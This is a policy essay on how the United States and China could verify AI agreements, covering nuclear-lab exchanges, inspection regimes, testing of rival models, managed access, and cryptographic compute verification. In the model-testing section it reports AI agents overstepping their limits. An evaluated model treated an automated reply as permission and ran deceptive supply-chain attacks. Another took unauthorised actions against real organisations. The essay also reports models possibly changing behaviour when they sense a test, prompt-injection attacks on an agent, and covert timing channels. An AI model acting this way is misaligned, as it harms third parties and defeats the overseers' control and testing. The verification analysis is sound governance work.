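The nearest precedent for Americans and Chinese inspecting each other's AI laboratories is a series of visits between the two countries' nuclear weapons laboratories. Hecker (2026), who directed Los Alamos National Laboratory from 1986 to 1997, describes these visits partly from memory in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*.

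In 1982 Harold Agnew, one of Hecker's predecessors, toured China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur as a private citizen. With his hosts' permission he took home some rock cores and gave them to Los Alamos, where scientists wanted to know how the ground at the test site would carry the shock of a test. The Chinese asked him many questions about American weapons, and by his account he told them very little.

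Five more Americans visited in June 1990. Only two were weapons scientists, and the other three worked on intelligence about foreign weapons. Hecker writes that their hosts knew this and still gave them extraordinary access. According to the American Foreign Service Association, what American visitors learned about the rock and the depth of the test tunnels later helped the United States estimate the power of Chinese weapons more precisely. When a Chinese delegation asked in 1994 to see the Nevada test site in return, the US Department of Energy refused.

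American officials therefore knew what such visits could yield when they proposed a formal programme. *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle, 1998) traces it to a State Department request of July 1994. The Americans wanted China to guard its nuclear material better and to join the treaty banning nuclear tests. The Chinese weapons laboratory agreed in 1995. Over the next few years the two sides held workshops on export controls and treaty monitoring, and demonstrated methods of protecting nuclear material.

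As safeguards, a group of American agencies approved every topic in advance and counterintelligence officers took part at the laboratories, according to *The Cox Committee Report*, a critique published at Stanford University (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999). The programme was also small, with two people at each of the three American laboratories.

In May 1999 a US House committee chaired by Christopher Cox reported that China had stolen classified information on seven American warheads, including the submarine-launched W88, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China*. The committee also presented the laboratory exchanges as a route by which secrets leaked. China denied stealing any nuclear secrets, and its officials argued that plenty of information on American weapons was public, the Arms Control Association reported.

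The Stanford critics found no evidence for the pipeline in the published report. The case on the W88 rested on a Chinese document that an informant had brought to the CIA. Even if the document contained American secrets, it didn't show where they had leaked. A 1998 review for the intelligence agencies, led by Admiral David Jeremiah, had been unable to determine how much of China's progress came from espionage, contact with foreign scientists, publications or its own research.

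Marco Di Capua, who wrote the Stanford chapter on the exchanges, worked at Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, and Hecker had run another, Los Alamos, so both had reasons to defend the programme. The critics also acknowledged that part of the committee's evidence might still be secret. A presidential advisory board severely criticised security at the laboratories, so secrets could have leaked in other ways. The public record gives no good reason to think they leaked through the exchanges, but it doesn't rule this out.

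The programme collapsed anyway. The committee's first conclusions came out in January 1999, and in February the Chinese told the Americans that joint work on verifying the test ban would have to wait, then cancelled other activities. Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014) reports that 15 years later the physicist Hui Zhang was still calling for the laboratories to resume cooperation, starting with less sensitive subjects. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Security between the United States and China* (2011) describes how some cooperation on securing nuclear and radioactive material continued under a separate agreement on peaceful technology.

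Visits to an AI laboratory could lead to similar accusations. A laboratory can lose secrets through hackers, departing employees or careless talk at conferences, and if a rival adopted one of its methods, inspectors who had visited recently would be easy to blame. The weapons laboratories chose what to discuss, because their exchanges didn't verify any limit, but inspectors looking for a violation at an AI laboratory would have to ask about things the host hadn't offered to show.

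### Who would do the inspecting

*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, June 2026) compares 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. It uses a database of arms control agreements kept by researchers at Uppsala University in Sweden.

In treaties between two states, the states themselves supplied the inspectors in 95% of cases. An international organisation supplied them in 4.9% of cases, compared with 47.4% in treaties among many states. If the comparison includes all 99 mechanisms, the last two percentages correspond to 3 of 61 and 18 of 38. The sample is small, and the mechanisms aren't independent, since one treaty often contains several. The figures also cover only what governments agreed to, not whether it worked or how much the inspectors learned beyond what they were there to verify.

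Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that an AI treaty among many states would need its own inspectorate. But most of the detailed proposals concern the United States and China. If an agreement between those two followed the usual pattern, each government would send its own officials into the other's data centres, as the United States and the Soviet Union sent inspectors to each other's missile plants at Votkinsk and Magna.

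Remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals that report to headquarters, could also reduce the number of visits. In the Uppsala data, international organisations used it eight to nine times as often as states inspecting each other did. Andersson Sundén and colleagues would make it the first layer of an AI treaty, with continuous data on electricity, chip exports and cloud computing. Inspectors would visit the largest sites routinely, and others when the data looked odd or a member state asked. This would keep foreigners out of most buildings most of the time, but it would also give them a long-running record of the kind Daley fears a rival could reanalyse years later.

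One proposal is for some inspections to start automatically when the data show unusual computing. Under existing treaties, a state has to accuse another before inspectors can make a special visit, and states rarely do so if the suspect has a powerful protector. An automatic rule would avoid the accusation, but a false alarm could open an innocent owner's site to inspectors. False alarms might be common, since normal use of AI chips changes quickly. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the procedures for inspecting chemical plants have barely changed since 1997, while AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months.

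The inspectorate would also struggle to keep its staff. Inspectors of nuclear and chemical sites earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW limits its inspectors to seven years of service. An AI inspector who left for a company would take with them whatever they remembered of its competitors' laboratories, even if they had never meant to spy.

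## Testing another country's AI models

Inspectors can count a rival's chips and, with more difficulty, find out what the chips are computing, but someone has to test the finished model to learn what it can do. For example, if two governments agreed not to release models that could hack into power stations without human help, each would have to test the other's models or trust the other's claims about them.

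A test gives information to both sides. The testers see how the model answers, and whoever runs the model can record what they asked.

### What each side learns

Testers who get a model before its release learn its abilities before the developer's customers and competitors do. They also find its weaknesses, such as wording that makes it ignore its safety rules. If the developer switches off the safeguards for the test, the testers see what the model would do for someone who had stolen it. Some testers can also read the model's reasoning, the working text it produces before an answer.

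A model's developer can learn from the tests which threats worry the testers. In 2024 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote that state-backed testers can build national-security information into their tests. If a ministry asks a model about one unusual way of making a nerve agent, the developer, and any spy on its staff, could infer that the ministry's chemists think the method might work.

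Good tests also take a lot of work. AISI put thousands of hours into its early ones. A developer that saw the questions could train its next model to answer them well, or to fail them on purpose.

How much each side learns depends largely on whose computers run the model:

| Form of access | What the testers learn | What the developer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | What any customer could learn, with the safeguards on | Every question, but perhaps not who is asking |
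| Deeper access to an unreleased model | Its abilities before release, often without safeguards | Every question, and how the testers get past refusals |
| Testing on the developer's premises | Possibly the model's inner workings and how staff train it | The questions, the testers' software and their names |
| Transfer of the weights | Anything they can find, for as long as they keep the copy | Nothing, unless the testers publish or the model gives them away |

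A ministry that uses the public interface can conceal its identity by using an ordinary customer account, but an AI agent may still identify it. AISI ran an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a closed test environment and tried to conceal who was running it. The agent named the institute, inferred the identity of a human operator and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

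*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "black-box access" for the limited view that a customer has. With grey-box access, testers also see some of the numbers inside the model, such as the probability it gave to each possible next word. These numbers can reveal how the developer built the model. Suppose a model computes scores for 100,000 possible next words from an internal list of 4,000 numbers. A tester who collected 5,000 full sets of scores would find that about 4,000 of them were enough to reproduce the rest, which would reveal the length of the list. Developers often keep that length secret.

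White-box access lets testers examine every part of a model, including its weights, and retrain it. A developer might allow this only on its own premises, where visitors could also pick up unpublished know-how, a risk that laboratory visits also carry. Charnock and colleagues warn that testers who work for several companies may unintentionally carry such knowledge from one to another.

Short testing periods also limit what testers can learn. Anthropic, an American AI company, gave AISI and the testing organisation Apollo Research less than a week with its model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

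A developer that hands over a model's weights can't get them back. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) recount in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* that Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in 2023, and that the full model soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Their study, which Google supported, leaves out testing by government regulators, and they say that some of the threats they list are still hypothetical.

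### British tests of American models

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but withheld it from public release so that hackers couldn't exploit it, according to *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*, an AFP report in The Standard. The British government was still able to test it.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* covers two kinds of test. In the simpler kind, the model tries to break into a target to find a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The harder kind is a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take people 20 hours. Mythos Preview took over the network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next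 best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

Nobody was defending the network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target.

AISI published the scores and a description of the network, but its account of the test doesn't describe how the model carried out the attacks. The results showed companies that weakly defended networks were in more danger than before, and also showed foreign intelligence services that Mythos Preview was worth stealing. A step-by-step record of the successful attacks would be much more useful to an attacker than the scores.

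*Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that by mid-May AISI had tested a newer version, which took over The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed Cooling Tower, a second network that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. A government can track a foreign laboratory's progress by testing successive versions of its models. But it needs more than ten attempts per version to measure how fast they are improving, because a rise from 3 successes to 6 on The Last Ones could easily be luck.

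AISI also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, with the filters that block cyberattacks switched off, to see whether the model would attack targets it had no permission to touch. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that, in a simulation, the model created fake identities to deceive software developers and slipped malicious code into open-source projects. It completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5.

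GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission first, and an automatic reply told it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. AISI had to read the reasoning to learn that the model suspected this. The institute's main doubt about the results was that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and changed its behaviour in response.

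This kind of finding would matter if an American AI agent attacked a Chinese company and the US government called it an accident. Chinese officials would have some reason to believe this, because a foreign institute had already published evidence that the model sometimes attacks without orders. They would have less reason to believe it if the only evidence came from OpenAI.

On 1 December 2026 AISI published its hardest cyber test so far. It spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with up-to-date defences and no planted way in, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. The median attempt took about 15 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every attempt it completed, and GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded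 in none.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists many reasons for caution. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and the network had no human defenders and lacked some standard Windows protections. A configuration mistake also let the models reach internal services more easily than AISI had intended. But the models built their own tools and worked out new techniques, which AISI had not seen in earlier tests of this kind.

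Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the network's design, responded by advising organisations to take old systems offline and to treat cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date. The centre is part of GCHQ, a signals intelligence agency that also breaks into foreign networks. Records of how an American model got through a hardened network would be useful for both defence and attack. There is no evidence that GCHQ has used them for attacks, and OpenAI would have little influence over that if it did.

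AISI added that the models could probably do more than it had shared. Every reader therefore learned that the published results were a minimum, but only the testers and perhaps the developer knew how much more the models might be able to do.

Such tests can also harm outsiders. To make one test realistic, AISI gave GPT-5.6 Sol live internet access and switched off its cyber filters. According to OpenAI, the model then took two unauthorised actions outside the simulated network. AISI acknowledges in its *Incident Report* that agents in a routine cyber test took sustained action against real people and organisations. Testing a rival's model with the same settings could cause the kind of incident that the US–China channel is meant to explain.

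### Pooling tests among allies

In April 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to test models together and to share research findings, access to models and expert staff. Later that year they jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. According to AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI have since given the testers nonpublic tools and safeguard details.

The American institute is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes what CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses websites on a customer's behalf. Early access helped CAISI's team understand how OpenAI had built the product, and the team later found two security flaws in the released version. The team at first thought other protections would stop attackers from using the flaws. It then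 combined the flaws with a trick that makes an AI agent obey a stranger's instructions. The attack worked about half the time, and could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the customer on other websites.

CAISI was testing a company in its own country. A foreign intelligence service that found the same flaws could have kept them for its own use. A developer therefore has to trust testers to report what they find, which takes more trust than letting them count chips.

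The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science connects the institutes of several countries. In July 2025 its members completed a joint exercise on how to test AI agents for behaviour such as leaking sensitive information, committing fraud and carrying out cyberattacks. At its 2026 meetings, including one in Seoul, the network discussed best practice and open questions in measurement. Sharing methods shows partners how skilled a tester is, but it doesn't require any country to hand over an unreleased model.

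The institutes publish only part of what they learn. AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues. Early on, Raconteur counted only two, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for which AISI had published performance tests. AISI's first trends report pooled two years of results. According to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, the report found that testers could get around the protections of every system, and that finding a method that worked across a model's safety rules now took several hours instead of minutes. Pooling the results lets AISI warn the public without telling attackers which company's model is easiest to abuse.

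### Chinese models on American computers

Chinese companies often publish their models' weights, so the US government can test these models without asking permission. This is unilateral monitoring, a term also used for satellite observation. CAISI has been responsible for checking such models for hidden flaws and foreign influence since the government refocused it on national security in 2025.

In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on rented American computers. It chose its tests in advance so that it couldn't pick the ones that made the model look bad, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published results to check that it was running the model properly.

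| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating software into another programming language (PortBench) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Difficult hacking tasks | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |

CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind American models. Judging by DeepSeek's figures, the gap was about two months. CAISI combined all the tests on a single scale, on which GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. A lead of 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time.

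The gap was widest on tests that DeepSeek had not chosen to report or whose questions it couldn't have seen. CAISI built PortBench and has not published its questions. It ran the model on computers outside DeepSeek's control, so the company couldn't record the questions. DeepSeek did learn from the published scores which kinds of task it needed to improve on, and Beijing learned Washington's estimate of how far behind China was.

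The estimate comes from the US government, which is competing with China. NIST titled its announcement of an earlier DeepSeek test *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The British results also show a gap, but suggest that in hacking it is smaller than the American estimate. AISI found that the best open-weight models, including V4 Pro, performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In July 2026, CAISI and AISI jointly tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3, and found that it trailed the leading American models on cyber tasks.

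China's openness here reverses the imbalance the CIA described in 1951, when American society was open and Soviet society closed. American testers can examine the inner workings of Chinese models, while the strongest American models stay on their owners' computers. But CAISI can test only the models that Chinese companies choose to release. A laboratory could keep a better one for itself or for the army.

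### Access required by law

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, applies to companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules with fines. Under Article 92 it can evaluate a model when a company's documents aren't enough to determine whether the company is complying, or to investigate risks that could affect the whole EU. It can demand access to the model through the company's interface or other technical means, including access to the source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

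Article 78 requires the Commission and everyone else involved to protect trade secrets and source code, keep the data secure and ask only for what they need. It does less to keep the Commission's suspicions secret. The Commission must state its purpose and reasons when it requests access, so the company will know at least roughly what the Commission is worried about.

A separate code of practice covers outside testers that these companies bring in themselves. Companies that sign it promise to give those testers enough information, time and access, including access to model versions without safeguards where appropriate. Charnock and colleagues point out that the code does not define what "appropriate" access means in practice.

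China's rules are partly similar. The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, an interview with the analyst Poe Zhao, explains that regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms of companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. Some companies must also pass a security assessment before launch. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has proposed more continuous oversight, in which an independent evaluator works inside a laboratory with an employee's level of access while the laboratory trains a model. Zhao says current Chinese rules give outside evaluators no such role.

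The European and Chinese testing powers both depend on a company wanting customers in the territory. A government can't use them to test a model that a foreign company keeps in its own country, and a company that distrusts the regulator can leave the market.

### Copying a model through its answers

A company can copy much of a model's ability without access to its weights. In a method called distillation, the company sends a strong model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. This saves much of the work of collecting data and experimenting to find out what to teach the new model.

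The more a model reveals about each answer, the more the copy can learn. Suppose the strong model ends a sentence with the word "bank". The copy learns one word. If the strong model also shows that it gave "bank" a probability of 60%, "shore" 30% and "edge" 10%, the copy learns how close the alternatives were. Training then adjusts the copy to make the sum

−Σ pᵢ log qᵢ

as small as possible, where pᵢ is the strong model's probability for word i and qᵢ is the copy's. The sum is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match. Written reasoning helps as well, because the copy can learn the steps as well as the result.

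In 2025 OpenAI said DeepSeek might have distilled its models in this way. Hurel and colleagues note that the accusation was about abuse of OpenAI's ordinary interface, not a break-in. The US government said it was looking into distillation by Chinese firms. By May 2026 the White House had accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology, according to The Standard, which doesn't specify whether this meant distillation. CAISI's tests can't show whether distillation took place, because a model that trails by eight months could have been trained on American models' answers or built on its developers' own research.

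Testing and distillation both involve sending a model questions and keeping the answers, but a distiller wants answers on every subject, while testers ask about a few dangerous ones. Tests can still involve a lot of text. GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes), so the 12 attempts probably used hundreds of millions. Much of this would have been the model rereading its own earlier work, and nearly all of it concerned one network.

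Developers worry more about what the testers' answers from the model contain than about how many they collect. With the safeguards off, testers collect answers that someone training a copycat model couldn't buy through the public interface. A hostile government could use these answers to train its own model to attack networks. A contract can forbid this, and an ally would probably comply, but if a rival broke the contract, the developer would have trouble proving it from the finished model.

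### What allies and rivals would gain

Britain learned from its 2026 tests what American models could do to British networks and could warn its companies. The American developers got free testing by experts with government knowledge of threats. Neither side had much reason to fear that the other would use the results in a war. In Coe and Vaynman's model, openness between such partners hardly changes what either would get from a conflict, so even deep access reduces their security only slightly.

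A rival would gain more from the same access, because it would learn about weapons that might be used against it and weaknesses it could exploit. The developer's country would also lose more, because it could not check whether the rival's testers had reported every flaw they found.

Test results would also be harder to trust between rivals, because the developer could supply a weaker model than the one it used. MIRI suggests testers might require proof that the two are the same. Special hardware could hide the model from the testers and the questions from the developer, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that current protections probably wouldn't stop every state.

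Even if testers have the right model, a low score might only mean that they didn't try hard enough. AISI has found that letting models use more computing power changes how capable they appear. To convince a rival that its model is dangerous, testers might have to show exactly how they got it to do something dangerous, which would reveal their method.

There is no public sign that the United States and China have tested each other's models by agreement. CAISI's tests of Chinese models needed no consent and gave China no access in return. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes official statements from September 2026, none of which mentions testing.

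Experts who spoke to VOA didn't expect the talks to extend to technological cooperation. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the summit's limited results might be close to the most that relations would allow. He said the United States was ahead, but China was close enough to believe it could catch up. In that situation, each government has a reason to hide its best model, the United States to protect its lead and China to conceal how close it is.

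The two governments could start by comparing test methods on models that anyone can download, without revealing any unreleased ones. Each side could share its less sensitive tests and withhold those that contain secret knowledge about weapons. Zhao points out that a Chinese government committee's latest safety guidance names models that deceive their evaluators and models that break out of test environments, both of which also concern American developers. Paul Triolo suggested that existing safety institutes could provide technical staff for the incident channel, and the same staff could compare test methods.

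## Ways to limit what a channel reveals

Two rival governments can compare test methods on public models without revealing much, but most of what they would want to check is secret. Negotiators and scientists have developed ways to check a secret thing while revealing little about it. Daley's concept of filterability can be used to judge all of these methods. It holds that the inspector should receive only information about compliance, and that the host should be able to check this. The method must also convince the inspector, since a host could meet both conditions by refusing all access.

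### Managed access at a suspect site

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member that suspects another of violating the treaty can request a "challenge inspection" of any site in that member's territory. The treaty text, published by the OPCW, sets out what the host may hide. The host learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors land. It can dispute the boundary of the area to be inspected, and it has up to 108 hours after they land to let them into the site. Until then, it must log the vehicles that leave, and the inspectors can watch the exits once they reach the site.

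Before the team enters, the host may clear papers from desks, cover equipment and log off computers. It can limit chemical tests to checking for banned or controlled substances, which keeps the plant's other products secret. In exceptional cases it can admit only one inspector to a room. The host must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it covered is unrelated to the accusation, for example by lifting one corner of a shroud or letting an inspector look in from the doorway.

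The host can also limit inspectors to a fixed number of buildings of their choice. Suppose a base has 40 buildings and the inspectors may enter any ten. If the host makes a banned chemical in four of the 40, the inspectors have a 70% chance of entering at least one of those four. If it uses only one building, their chance is 25%. Thirty buildings stay closed, but the host can't choose which, so it has to prepare all 40.

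These rules partly depend on the host's good faith. The treaty forbids a host to use managed access to conceal a violation, but inspectors can't check what is under a shroud. If the host's other evidence of compliance is poor, the team can only report how much access it got.

Managed access also lets some information escape. A shroud shows where the host keeps something it cares about, and the host may point out its sensitive areas at the opening briefing. The host could cover some ordinary machines too, so that inspectors can't tell which shrouds matter. No citizen of the accusing or the accused state may serve on the team, but the accusing state may send an observer. The team keeps the observer informed of its findings, and the observer can talk to the accusing state's embassy throughout. The treaty forbids inspectors to record irrelevant things they happen to see, but they will remember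 some of them, so managed access only partly passes Daley's test.

The convention's limits on inspection would work less well at an AI laboratory. Turning off the computers at a chemical plant hides little that inspectors need, because the evidence is in the pipes and the soil, but in a data centre the evidence is on the computers. Chemical traces may also survive for 108 hours, while a laboratory's logs might not. The convention exempts people and their private cars from searches on the way out, but a copy of a model's weights could fit in a pocket.

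### Devices that show only the answer

A machine can reveal less than a human inspector would if it measures only what is needed to verify the treaty. Inspectors under the INF Treaty had equipment that distinguished missile types by their neutron emissions, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 one, so inspectors could tell them apart by the pattern of neutrons outside the canister, without opening it. CargoScan, the X-ray machine at Votkinsk, worried its hosts more because it produced an image.

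Detailed radiation readings from a warhead can reveal its design. An information barrier therefore puts the detector and a small computer in a shielded box. The two sides first agree on a question, such as whether a closed container holds more than a certain mass of plutonium. The computer compares the detector's reading with the agreed figure, lights a green or red lamp, and erases the reading.

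Whichever state builds the box could tamper with it. The inspecting state might hide a memory in it that saves the readings for its weapons scientists, and the host might hide a switch that turns the lamp green for an empty container. The forum post *If you can't trust then verify* claims that in decades of talks the United States and Russia never agreed on a chip design that both could trust, because each feared that the other's spies had tampered with it, though each was willing to trust its own chips. A forum post is weak evidence about negotiations, but the fear is technically sound. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, conclude that nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it.

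Destroying some of the chips can help the host detect rigged equipment. The inspecting state could bring 20 identical boxes, let the host pick ten to take apart, and use one of the others. If one box was rigged, the host would have an even chance of picking it. If all of them were, the host would certainly have a rigged one to examine, but its engineers would still have to recognise the tampering. Tampering is easier to spot in old, simple electronics, whose parts are large enough to examine.

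### Comparing warheads in zero knowledge

In 2014 the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a method in which the inspector's equipment never records the secret. It adapts the zero-knowledge proof, a way to convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) gives the example of a drug developer that wants to convince a prospective partner of a conclusion about a molecule without revealing its structure.

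The inspectors start with one warhead they accept as genuine, perhaps because they chose it at random from a deployed missile. The host claims that a second, closed container holds the same type. The host fires a beam of neutrons through each object at a row of detectors. Dense parts of a warhead stop more neutrons, so the counts amount to a picture of the design. To hide it, the host loads each detector beforehand with the number of counts that a genuine warhead would leave it short of an agreed total. With invented figures and a total of 5,000:

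| Detector | Loaded beforehand | Genuine warhead adds | Total | Fake adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4,100 | 900 | 5,000 | 900 | 5,000 |
| B | 3,600 | 1,400 | 5,000 | 1,900 | 5,500 |
| C | 4,700 | 300 | 5,000 | 650 | 5,350 |

The inspectors see only the totals. A genuine warhead produces a total of 5,000 at every detector, which they knew in advance. The fake lets too many neutrons through to detectors B and C.

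Real counts vary by chance, typically by about the square root of the number, so a total of 5,000 would vary by about 71. The fake's totals differ from 5,000 by five and seven times that amount. But the variation could also reveal how many counts the warhead adds. If the host loaded detector A with exactly 4,100 every time, only the 900 new counts would vary, by about 30, and an inspector who repeated the test could square 30 to get 900. The host therefore has to let the preloaded number vary too, as if it had come from real neutrons, so that the total varies by about 71 whatever the warhead adds.

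A dishonest host might load a special set of detectors to suit its fake, so the inspectors decide at random which set goes with which object. The host would have a 50% chance of passing one round and about a 0.1% chance of passing ten.

For an honest host, this method comes closest to passing Daley's test, because the host loads the detectors itself and knows what the inspectors will read. But the host has to place the warhead precisely, because if it sits slightly crooked, the totals near its edges will be wrong and will show the inspectors where the edges are. Both sides also have to guard the loaded detectors, since anyone who read one before the measurement would learn part of the design. The measurement shows only that two objects match, so it is useful only if the first one is real.

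### Fingerprints of a computation

Verifying an AI agreement is harder than checking whether two objects match, because inspectors would want to know whether anything in a large and changing collection of computations broke a rule. Most proposals use a cryptographic commitment, a short string calculated from a file that acts as its fingerprint. In practice, nobody can find a second file with the same fingerprint, so a host that hands over the fingerprint today can keep the file secret and still prove next year that the file hasn't changed.

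One fingerprint can also cover many files. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes Merkle trees, in which a computer fingerprints each piece of data, then fingerprints the fingerprints in pairs until only one remains. With about a million records, the host can prove that any one of them belongs to the set by showing 20 fingerprints, without revealing the other records. A rival could still guess the contents of a short record and check the guess by calculating its fingerprint and seeing whether it matches. Adding a long random number to each record before fingerprinting it prevents this.

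Harack and colleagues propose roughly the following procedure:

1. Devices on the data centre's network record the traffic between chips and fingerprint it.
2. The inspecting state receives the fingerprints, and the host keeps the traffic.
3. The inspecting state later asks to check some of the records.
4. The host sends them, encrypted, to a data centre that both sides built and guard, where neither can read the other's data.
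5. A program there confirms that the records match the fingerprints, tests them against the rules and releases only the result.

Checking a small random sample of jobs may be enough to detect forbidden ones. Suppose a site runs a million jobs a day, 1,000 of them forbidden, and the program checks 1,000 chosen at random. It has a 63% chance of finding a forbidden job on the first day and more than a 99.9% chance within a week. The sample has to come from a complete record, so the inspecting state also needs to know that no cable bypasses the devices.

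*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, by Naci Cankaya of MIRI, proposes a design that avoids the shared data centre. The host's confidential data never leaves its own site, even encrypted, and the checking takes place in an isolated room there. This protects the host against a rival that stores encrypted files, hoping to decrypt them later. It also avoids gathering several countries' secrets in one building. The inspecting state, however, has to trust a checking room on its rival's territory, with its own equipment and guards inside.

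Cankaya's design guards against rigged devices without needing one that both sides trust. Separate processors from different suppliers fingerprint the same traffic, and a mismatch shows that one of them is faulty or rigged. The host receives a copy of everything the recording devices send out, so it can confirm that they sent only fingerprints. This check is the part of the design that best fits Daley's second condition. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a similar gateway, but only schematically.

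Nobody has shown that such a system would withstand a determined government. Harack and colleagues think states largely can't verify compliance with rules on data centre computing today, but could within a few years if they made a serious effort. The monitoring devices might take only months to build, but the researchers say the cost and difficulty of installing them widely are unknown. Cankaya calls his paper a working draft and asks readers to find its mistakes.

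False alarms may also undo some of the protection. Cankaya points out that a mismatched fingerprint might come from cheating or from a cosmic ray that changed one digit. He wants the two sides to agree in advance on a series of investigative steps, each revealing more than the last. An inspecting state that could deliberately cause mismatches could then use them to demand more access.

He also thinks that totals, such as the computing power used in training, show too little about compliance with most worthwhile rules, so he wants evidence of every job. Because the system would collect nearly everything and rely on a filter to release almost none of it, a filter failure could expose far more of the host's information than a declaration of totals would.

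### Sealed areas inside chips

Many AI chips already contain something like an information barrier, called a trusted execution environment. This is a sealed area of the chip that encrypts data to keep it from everyone outside, including the machine's owner. The chip can also sign a statement identifying the program running inside. Two governments could agree on a program, load their secrets into the sealed area and receive only the program's answer. Because leading chips already have this feature, Harack and colleagues think it could spread quickly.

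The signature is only as trustworthy as the company that made the chip. If an American company built it, China would have to believe that the US government could not forge the signature or open the seal, and the United States would have the same worry about a Chinese chip. Cankaya thinks it unlikely that rival states would trust commercial suppliers to resist foreign governments, let alone the suppliers' own governments. Whoever holds the chip can also attack it with laboratory instruments, so Cankaya would rely on guards and cameras as well as seals.

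A perfect seal would still let the program's answers out. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026), which deals with companies and their customers, warns that these answers may reveal more than anyone intended. It mentions an OpenAI system that checks private conversations for safety problems and releases only a limited set of signals agreed in advance. Even a fixed set of answers can carry a hidden message through timing. For example, a rigged program could send four extra bits by choosing which of 16 seconds to answer in. The two sides would therefore have to fix the timing of the answers as well as the wording.

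Zero-knowledge proofs could remove the need to trust the chip. The host would express the computation as a large set of equations and prove that it knew numbers satisfying all of them, without revealing the numbers. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* explains that one common technique checks a sum of 2ⁿ terms in n rounds of questions, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds. A host could use such a proof to show that a model with a certain fingerprint gave a certain answer. The proof wouldn't show that the model was safe or that the host had no other model.

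Producing these proofs for large models takes a lot of computation, and Cankaya would use them only if they mature. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* adds that quick proofs are limited when a computation repeatedly queries an outside source, even if nothing has to stay secret.

### Measuring the leak

Daley wants a technical body to state what each monitoring device can reveal beyond the compliance answer, then test how much leaks when someone queries the device repeatedly or combines its answers with other data. He mentions recent work on minimal disclosure that gives a way to measure and reduce leakage in six narrow verification tasks. He doesn't think this work shows that a whole monitoring system is filterable when it faces a hostile state.

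One standard measure of information is the bit. An answer whose possible values have probabilities pᵢ carries, on average,

−Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ bits.

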